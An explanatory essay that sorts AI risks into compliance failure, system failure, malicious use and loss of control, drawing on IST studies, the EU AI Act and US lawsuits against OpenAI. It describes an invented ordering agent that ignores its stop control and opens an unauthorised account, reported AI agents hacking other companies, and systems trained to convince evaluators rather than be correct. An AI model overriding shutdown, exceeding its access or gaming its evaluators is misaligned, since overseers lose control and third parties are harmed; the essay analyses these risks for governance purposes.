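# Compliance failure, system failure, malicious use and loss of control: four categories of AI risk and how they differ

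## The four categories and how to tell them apart

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) already in use often divide them into four categories. In a compliance failure, an organisation fails to meet its duties. In a system failure, a system fails to do its job. In malicious use, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. In a loss of control, people can no longer stop or correct a system that has gone beyond its limits. One event can fall into several categories, and how it is classified matters in practice because a fine, a software fix, a police investigation and an emergency shutdown remedy different problems.

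### Basic terms

A harm is damage to something people have reason to protect, such as a patient's health, a company's money or a citizen's privacy. A risk is a harm that may happen, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. The four categories apply to both risks and incidents, but incidents are easier to sort because people can examine what happened.

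The developer is the organisation that builds and trains an AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to work for its own staff or customers. A company that trains a model and also sells a service built on it is both. The developer can change the model, while the deployer decides where it runs and what it may access, so a court or an insurer will want to know which of them was at fault. Prickett (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over AI wrongdoing, and that recent cases of AI hacking other organisations' systems have raised liability worries for deployers too.

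An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. If a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose, the nurse may notice the error before acting on it. An agent with access to the pharmacy's ordering system may place the order before the nurse notices.

### Four definitions

- Compliance failure: an organisation or person does not meet a duty set by law, standard, contract or internal policy.
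- System failure: an AI system does not work as its makers or operators intended, though nobody meant harm.
- Malicious use: a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Many writers call this misuse.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside its authorised limits, and people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result.

Harm is not part of the definition of compliance failure. A company can break a rule for years and injure nobody.

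A case counts as loss of control only if an agent goes beyond its permissions and people cannot stop or undo what it does. An email cannot be unsent, but if the agent had permission to send it, nobody has lost control of the agent. If an agent goes beyond its permissions but halts as soon as someone tells it to, the case is only a system failure.

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. It can cause a system failure or a loss of control, and it is easy to confuse with loss of control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for instance, defines its category "lack of control enforcement" as the risk from systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. A system can fit that definition even when people can still switch it off.

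### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this vocabulary appears in a series of studies from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank in Silicon Valley. The first, *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer 2023), published in December 2023, examines how the dangers of a powerful general-purpose model change as its developer gives outsiders more access. It uses six categories of risk: a race to the bottom among developers, malicious use, capability overhang (abilities that a model's developers did not foresee), compliance failure, "taking the human out of the loop", and the reinforcing of bias.

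Malicious use and compliance failure appear on the list by name. Loss of control falls under "taking the human out of the loop", which Brammer explained by the worry that people might one day lose control of AI systems. But that heading also included any model that acts on its own decisions without a human check, which a deployer might deliberately allow. System failure is missing. The closest items are capability overhang and bias, and neither would cover an ordinary malfunction.

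IST then studied some of these risks individually. In *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, Kangeter (2024) examined malicious use, by which he meant using AI models against the safety and security of a person, a group or a whole society. His examples range from fraud to conflict between states. He called this a "downstream" risk, which comes from how people interact with a model, whereas an "upstream" risk comes from the model's training and development.

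The next study covered compliance failure, in two parts. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) began with the 2023 study's idea of an "inability or unwillingness" to follow safety procedures, verification mechanisms and legal requirements. It then widened this to cover laws, government guidance, norms, standards and an organisation's own policies, including confidential ones. A company can therefore fail to comply by breaking a rule that no outsider knows exists. The definition given above leaves out non-binding norms and guidance but adds contracts.

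The first part also defined two terms close to "developer" and "deployer", and *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) kept them. "AI builders" develop models, and "AI users" are everyone else who deploys or uses the technology. In ordinary English a user is the person at the keyboard, which is a good reason to prefer "deployer" for a hospital or a bank.

The phrase "AI system failures" appears in that sequel and again in a briefing the following month from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In April 2025, IST ran a crisis exercise in Washington in which participants played US government agencies and foreign states. According to IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first heard about malicious usage, AI system failures and cybersecurity, then worked through ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading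 AI laboratory. The exercise covered three of the four categories, leaving out compliance failure. *Responding to the Unknown* does not define a system failure, but in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, Brian Tse of the company Concordia AI describes "accidents and malfunctions" as unintended errors with potentially serious consequences, such as a medical misdiagnosis.

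*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. It proposes a set of warning signs for this state, and names malicious use and compliance failure as risks that IST had already explored.

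The four categories come from several publications, none of which lists all four together. Other schemes divide AI risk differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the South Korean internet company NAVER uses only two categories, misuse and loss of control, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several schemes with three or four.

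Some of these distinctions are about thirty years old. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces a 1994 classification of computer-related risks by the computer scientist Peter Neumann, which has separate entries for design flaws, inadvertent mistakes, wilful misuse and equipment malfunction. But it has no obvious place for a system that nobody can stop.

### Four questions for sorting a case

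The following questions come from none of the works above. They are a simple sorting tool that follows from the definitions.

1. Did a person mean harm?
2. Did the system do what its makers and operators intended?
3. Did anyone breach a duty?
4. Could people still stop, correct or reverse what happened?

A case is malicious use if a person meant harm and used the system to do it. It is a system failure if nobody used the system that way and it departed from what its makers or operators intended. It is a compliance failure if it involves a breach of duty, even if it also fits another category. It is a loss of control if the system has gone beyond its authorised limits and people can neither stop it nor undo the result.

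The question about harm concerns only people. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can itself intend anything, but sorting risks into the four categories doesn't require settling that dispute.

A fatal error is not necessarily a loss of control, even though nobody can reverse a death. Under the IST definition, control is lost when an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. If an agent's error kills a patient but staff can switch the agent off before it reaches the next one, they can still constrain the outcome, so the answer to the question about stopping and reversing is yes. The death may be far worse than many losses of control, but it belongs in a different category because loss of control is defined by recoverability, not severity.

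However, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) does treat reversibility as important. The 2026 study grades loss-of-control risk on a scale of severity, and in IST's *Q&A* (2026) Ritika Verma says that the step from level three to level four depends on whether people can still, in theory, reverse the situation.

### One hospital, four versions

The questions can be applied to an invented example in which a hospital buys an AI agent from a software company. The software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Each night the agent compares the stock of medicines on the wards with the patients' prescriptions, and orders more from a wholesaler when a medicine is running low. National rules require the hospital to have a pharmacist test the agent on old orders before using it. The contract requires the developer to supply a working stop control.

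The hospital is in a hurry and starts using the agent without the pharmacist's test. The agent happens to order correctly for months, and no patient is harmed.

The hospital runs the test and the agent passes. Some weeks later, the agent misreads a prescription for 50 micrograms as 50 milligrams and orders a thousand times the amount the patient needs. The pharmacist sees the delivery, corrects the order and sends the boxes back.

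A pharmacy employee enters opioid prescriptions for patients who do not exist. The agent orders the drugs, and the employee takes them home to sell. A manager notices the pattern and blocks the account.

In this case, the staff cannot stop the agent's orders. The shelves are full, so they use the stop control, but the agent keeps ordering. They cancel its password, but it has opened another account with the wholesaler without permission, and they cannot get into that account. Deliveries keep coming, and the hospital keeps paying for them.

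| Version | Did a person mean harm? | Did the system do what its makers and operators intended? | Did anyone breach a duty? | Could people still stop, correct or reverse it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | No | Yes | Yes, the hospital | Yes | Compliance failure |
| Misread unit | No | No | No | Yes | System failure |
| Diverted drugs | Yes, the employee | Yes | Yes, the employee | Yes | Malicious use and compliance failure |
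| Orders that staff cannot stop | No | No | Yes, the developer | No | Loss of control, system failure and compliance failure |

Two of the four versions fall into more than one category. The categories can overlap because the questions separately concern intent, performance, duty and recoverability, and the answer to one seldom settles the others.

Whether someone has breached a duty depends on the rules that apply, so nobody can determine it by examining the agent. In the case of the orders that staff cannot stop, there would be no compliance failure if the contract had no clause about the stop control and no other rule required one, but the same boxes would still be delivered.

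The diverted drugs show why it helps to ask whose duty is at issue. The employee breached a legal duty by stealing them, and most malicious use also breaches a duty. But a regulator reviewing the hospital's compliance will usually want to know whether the hospital had the controls it was supposed to have, and on the facts given, it did.

Two of the versions can occur together. If the hospital skips the test that would have caught the misread unit, a lawyer will call this a compliance failure and an engineer will call it a system failure, and both will be right. IST's own terms make this overlap harder to see. Tkeshelashvili and Saade divide compliance failures into institutional, procedural and performance failures, and they count it as a performance failure when "an automated system" does not perform as intended. That would make the misread unit a compliance failure even at a hospital that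 had followed every rule. Yet in the sequel they warn readers not to confuse unintended consequences with compliance failure. The second position is better because asking about performance and duty separately lets an assessor record that the agent went wrong without implying that anybody broke a rule.

System failure and loss of control also overlap, because a system failure can cause a loss of control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists malfunctions, security breaches, flawed programming and the speed of computers among the possible causes of a loss of control. The agent that opened its own account may have done so because of a bug as ordinary as the misread unit. In that case, "system failure" describes how the trouble began, and "loss of control" describes what people were able to do about it.

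The answer to the fourth question depends on who counts as "people". The same taxonomy distinguishes a loss of local control, where the humans legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where no human can. The hospital has lost only local control, because the wholesaler could still refuse to ship and the developer might be able to cut the agent off from its own servers. IST's definition refers to the human operator, so by that standard the staff lost control when neither the stop control nor cancelling the password worked. If the wholesaler closes the account at noon, the answer to the fourth question changes from "no" to "yes".

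## Compliance failure: when organisations do not meet their duties

The best argument for treating compliance failure as the main concern is that managers and regulators should start with the rules and procedures that organisations control. A company decides whether to test an AI model before release, whether to train its staff and who has the authority to stop a launch. It cannot choose whether criminals will try to misuse the model, and it cannot foresee every mistake the model will make. Many past disasters also happened after an organisation ignored a rule or a warning.

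The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which killed seven people, is a good example. As Tkeshelashvili and Saade recount in the first part of their compliance study for IST, the people who decided to launch did not know about recent problems with the shuttle's O-ring seals, although engineers had given warnings. The seals needed a better design, but the warnings could have reached the people in charge without any new engineering. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought NASA might have handled the pressure of its flight schedule if it had insisted on the thorough procedures it used in the Apollo years.

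Officials now accuse AI companies of giving in to the same pressure. California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2026. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The state still has to prove that. Bonta's complaint is about priorities, which a company can change without any scientific advance.

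### Eleven disasters and three types of failure

The first part of the IST study, from December 2024, examines eleven cases, from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 to a worldwide computer outage in 2024. All come from what Tkeshelashvili and Saade call AI-adjacent industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They sort the failures into three types:

- Institutional failure: leaders do not commit to compliance. They set no policies, or they give nobody the position and authority to enforce them. The examples are the bank Lehman Brothers, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the blood-testing company Theranos.
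- Procedural failure: the organisation has policies, but its internal procedures and staff training do not match them. The examples are Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.
- Performance failure: an employee does not follow an established process, or an automated system does not perform as intended, and the result is undesirable. The examples are Three Mile Island again and the 2024 outage.

The Theranos case shows how an institution's failure can harm the public. The company said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. It had a legal duty to meet basic quality standards in its laboratories but did not. It never properly validated its technology or submitted it to peer review, and it gave investors and business partners falsified lab reports. As a result, patients received inaccurate test results. The company collapsed in 2018, and a jury later found its founder, Elizabeth Holmes,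 guilty of defrauding investors.

Boeing added a flight control system to its 737 MAX to counteract the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. The company underestimated how much the system could affect flight safety, did not adequately explain it to pilots or regulators, and did not train pilots properly to deal with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration might have caught these omissions, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An engineer could fairly call this a design flaw in the software, but the neglected duties explain why the flaw was still there when the aircraft carried passengers.

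These histories illustrate the argument, but they can't show how often a neglected duty leads to disaster. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked in an interview how the two researchers had picked their cases, Tkeshelashvili answered that some were well documented and already familiar to a broad audience. To estimate how often neglect leads to disaster, a researcher would also need to study companies that neglected the same duties without serious consequences, and companies that followed every rule and failed anyway. Hindsight is also a problem, because after a crash investigators can nearly always find a procedure that somebody skipped.

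One of the study's AI cases involves iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. In 2023 it settled a suit in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused it of programming its job application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software rejected more than 200 people. According to the agency, the software worked as the company had programmed it, and the company broke the law by using it.

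### Where performance failure overlaps with system failure

The hospital's misread prescription broke no rule, yet it would count as a performance failure under IST's definition. The outage of 19 July 2024 raises the same problem. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike had tested the update automatically and by hand, though apparently less rigorously than other updates. Tkeshelashvili and Saade suggest inadequate risk assessment and insufficient testing as possible failures, but they do not name a law, contract or company policy that CrowdStrike broke. Unless someone can name one, the outage was only a system failure. If CrowdStrike's own policy required a test that its staff left out, it was also a compliance failure.

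The label "compliance failure" affects where people look for a remedy. A manager who hears it will probably look for someone to retrain or discipline, even though the fault may be in code that passed every required test.

### Thirty-nine strategies, from data collection to shutdown

In the second part of the study, from March 2025, Tkeshelashvili and Saade offer 39 prevention strategies, 22 technical and 17 on policy, and assign each to a stage in the life of an AI system. The strategies for the first three stages apply only to developers, but from deployment onwards they apply to deployers too. The table gives one of the more specific strategies for each stage.

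| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developer | Publish a "data card" that records where the data came from, how engineers prepared it and how they protected privacy |
| Model architecture | Developer | Publish a "model card" that states the model's intended uses, known limits and the uses it is unfit for |
| Training and evaluation | Developer | Require the model to pass set safety tests before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars |
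| Deployment | Developer and deployer | Record incidents, including "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and set out who must hear of them |
| Application | Developer and deployer | Limit how many queries one user can send in a given time |
| User interaction | Developer and deployer | Let people opt out of automated decisions and deal with a human |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Developer and deployer | Write down when staff must shut the system down at once, how they do it and how they verify that it has stopped |

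The shutdown strategy is probably the most useful of these, because it includes verification. In the hypothetical hospital, staff used the stop control, but the agent kept ordering medicines. If they had rehearsed a shutdown and confirmed that the orders stopped, they might have discovered the faulty control before the agent had access to a wholesaler. Periodic reviews by independent outsiders and human approval for high-risk actions would also have helped.

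Other items on the list are much vaguer, such as the advice to set up a compliance team from several departments. Some appear twice, including privacy-preserving technologies and the watermarking of AI-generated content. Tkeshelashvili and Saade drew the list from existing frameworks, more than 20 interviews and working group discussions. They did not measure how much any of the strategies reduces failures. They accept that an organisation may be unable to adopt all 39, and advise it to choose according to the risks of its work.

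Each of the strategies becomes a duty only when a law, a binding standard, a contract or the company's own policy requires it. Without such a requirement, ignoring the strategies is not a compliance failure.

### Duties and penalties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act now makes several of these practices compulsory. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets special rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as marking exams or sorting job applications. It also places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks.

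Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises the duties of these providers. They must document relevant information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures to keep people in control of a model, to prevent it from manipulating them, and to reduce the risks it poses to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. A provider of such a model that takes none of these measures commits a compliance failure even if people never lose control of the model.

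EU law calls the dangers of the most advanced AI models "systemic risks". Elsewhere, the phrase often means harm from the widespread use of AI rather than from any one model.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. As 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose, Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. The office can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

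*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has changed other parts of the timetable. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ninth banned practice. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the new ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

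### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In the United States, officials have relied mostly on older and more general laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share a legal team and large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and rushed out new models after too little safety testing.

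In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

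The suits include claims of both breach of duty and product defect, which makes them useful for separating the two. Arizona's claims, which Zweifel-Keegan sets out in *A view from DC*, rest entirely on consumer protection law. Arizona alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made false statements about safety, human oversight and the product's suitability for teenagers. A court deciding that claim has to compare what the company told people with the facts, and the same chatbot sold with an accurate warning might not have deceived anyone.

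Arkansas makes similar claims but adds negligence and defective design. A defective design claim is about the product itself, and honest advertising does not make a dangerous design safe. Negligence is again about conduct, specifically whether the company took reasonable care. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, went further and included strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation for a dangerous product even if it took reasonable care, so a state would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

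A legal defect is not always a system failure either. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. If that is true, a chatbot that flatters a troubled teenager is working as OpenAI intended, so there is no system failure, though a court might still find the design defective. By contrast, presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give dangerous medical advice, so each instance is a system failure, whether or not the company broke a duty.

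The remedies follow the same division. The eight states want civil penalties, which punish a breach, and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, which would deal with a defect. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models. Some of the suits also include claims about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

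More states have sued since. Texas filed a consumer protection case later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### Breach without harm, harm without breach

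A developer that releases a general-purpose model in the EU and never publishes the summary of its training content has broken the AI Act and could face a fine. The omission may leave nobody worse off, since it doesn't change the model's answers.

Even such cases bear on risk. The summary lets outsiders, such as authors who suspect that a developer copied their books, learn something they would otherwise have to take on trust. Duties to test and report also serve their purpose before any harm occurs. A company that skips a test and is lucky enough to avoid harm may conclude that the test was unnecessary. At CrowdStrike, a run of successful updates had given the company confidence in the process that later let a faulty one through.

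Suppose an exam board used AI to mark essays in 2026, and the system gave several hundred good essays low marks at random, so students lost university places. The Commission lists exam marking among the high-risk uses, but the duties for those uses do not apply until December 2027. The errors followed no pattern of race, sex or age, so discrimination law would not help the students. If the board tested the system with reasonable care and kept its promises to the students, it may have broken no rule. The students were still harmed, and the cause was a system failure.

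Lawmakers can also move the line while the harm stays the same. A company that sold a "nudification" app in November 2026 did the same damage to the people in the pictures as a company that sells one now, but only the present seller breaks the AI Act's new ban. (Other laws may have forbidden both.)

General duties make cases like the exam board's rarer than they might seem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, insists in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an exemption for AI. Similarly, in a case alleging that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against an applicant, a federal judge found nothing in the anti-discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating a decision to software from delegating it to a person. Negligence law also requires reasonable care, even for products no legislator has considered, so a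 careless company has usually broken some duty.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade accept that there will be some harms that even a careful organisation would not have foreseen, because models can turn out to have abilities that their developers did not expect. An investigator who looks only for broken rules will miss these harms, which may be the ones that most need attention. This seems to be the main weakness in the case for starting with compliance.

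### The paperwork objection

An organisation can satisfy a rule and forget its purpose. Many of IST's strategies produce documents, such as data cards, model cards and deployment plans, and a company could have all of them and still have an unsafe product. Theranos had lab reports and Boeing had a certified aircraft, but their products were unsafe. The states similarly accuse OpenAI of putting up what Bernard and Hendrix call a "façade of safety". Their examples include the age rating of its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Impractical rules make the problem worse, because developers may ignore them or devise workarounds.

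Paperwork fails mainly when no outsider checks it. Theranos avoided peer review, and the US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of its own certification. This is why IST's list includes independent reviews, and why it matters that the Commission can evaluate a model itself rather than rely on the provider's description. Documents and public promises also give investigators something to hold a company to. The states can compare OpenAI's statements about safety with chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. If the company had promised nothing, it would have been harder to sue for deception. This also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend fewer promises, so the law needs to set a minimum that companies cannot opt out of.

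How far the reply succeeds depends on who checks compliance. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities, which will handle much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, were behind schedule. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be, although the deadline was August 2025. When an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

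The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers. It has 36 people to evaluate the models, so it will probably depend on insiders to tell it what to investigate.

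## System failure: when AI does not work as intended

An organisation can meet every duty and still run a system that goes wrong, as the exam board might have done. Safety engineers have a strong argument for worrying about such cases first. Ordinary faults can cause a serious accident, and so can sound parts that work badly together, even if nobody intends harm and the machine has no aims of its own. Everyone who relies on an AI system runs this risk each time they use it.

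### When every part works and the whole fails

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that safety and reliability are different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. Reliable parts may not add up to a safe system, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows, though engineers often assume they do.

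As the spacecraft came down towards Mars, it unfolded its landing legs. The movement produced stray electrical signals, as expected. But the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered what would happen when the two operated together.

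Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks. By her definition none of the lander's components failed, but it was still a system failure because the spacecraft as a whole did not do what its makers intended. Better legs or more carefully checked code would not have saved it, since both would have passed their tests.

An AI agent has several parts: a model, a set of instructions, connections to databases and other software, and usually a person who is supposed to check the results. A developer who tests only the model, however thoroughly, leaves the other parts untested.

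Leveson also points out that "failure" makes sense only relative to a requirement. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because no designer promised they could stop a car in that distance. This idea is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Nobody writes a specification for every question a chatbot may receive, so people can disagree about whether a bad answer is a malfunction or the result of a use the product was never meant for. What the makers and operators intended settles many of these cases, but not all.

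Reliability can even work against safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but does more damage when it does because the pressure is higher. Similarly, a pharmacist who catches the AI agent in a mistake every week will keep checking its orders, but after a year without one she may stop and miss the next mistake.

### How malfunctions happen

Many malfunctions begin with a wrong specification, in which people train or instruct a system to achieve a measurable substitute for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted correct answers but used feedback from human evaluators to reward AI systems for answers the evaluators approved of. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate.

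A system can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training, because some of the patterns it learned hold only in the training examples. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so no test on the training levels could have distinguished the two goals. Researchers count this as a form of misalignment, but a more ordinary version could occur in a hospital when a ward changes its prescription form.

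Faulty connections to other software are the failures most like the Mars lander case. Suppose the hospital's stock database counts boxes and the wholesaler's ordering system counts tablets. Both work as documented, but the agent passes a number from one to the other without converting it, so the ward asks for 20 boxes and gets 20 tablets. Bengio and colleagues list a real case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. When several agents divide up a job, one agent's error can also carry over into the work of the others.

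Finally, people may trust the output too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises research by Ji and colleagues on programmers who skipped critical review of AI-generated code and rated it as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. The paper treats this as compounding the flaws in the code itself. Lack of time can also lead people to skip review. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported on a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local counsel, one of the three, said he had received the filing at the last minute. He still took responsibility, and the judge did not fine him.

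### Why language models guess

A language model can give a confident false answer even when the specification looks reasonable and the question is ordinary. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

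Their explanation has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate errors, and they prove a lower limit:

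error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training data, and it is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is also small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones, as with birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if every statement in the training data is true.

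Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this training because of how developers score the results. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has an answer that is 20% likely to be correct. Giving that answer has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would score higher on average even if the answer were only 1% likely to be correct.

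If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score of the same guess is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model does better to say "I don't know". The table shows how the penalty changes the value of an answer at three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the answer is correct | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

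Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being correct is above t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2.) They found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". They think adding a few special tests for hallucination will do little to reduce it while the main tests still reward guesses.

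This argument about incentives does not measure how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a rival explanation, which blames human raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with them. It also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, which would seem to include "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, so by their definition a model could avoid hallucination by always declining to answer, though it would be useless. The practical question is whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence on this is fairly encouraging, since larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

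Giving a model a search tool reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards guessing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues finding that legal research tools with built-in search hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Failures in courts, clinics and customer service

The law has the best public record of AI hallucinations, because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented citations or other material. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more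 than 800 with licensed lawyers. In one New York case, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Charlotin himself does not think hallucinations are a major problem. His count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models and tools. This is good evidence that the problem will not grow with the use of AI. But Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations, which are necessarily more numerous. Fake cases are also the easiest legal errors to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions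 that a court had since set aside, errors that can't be found by checking whether a case exists.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such an answer does not necessarily injure a patient, since a doctor may reject it or the patient may ignore it. However, they also report documented harm from AI errors, including misdiagnoses. In transport, they cite an airline chatbot that told a customer about reduced fares for bereaved passengers under a policy that did not exist. The customer had no reason to doubt it, because the airline's own website would normally be the place to check.

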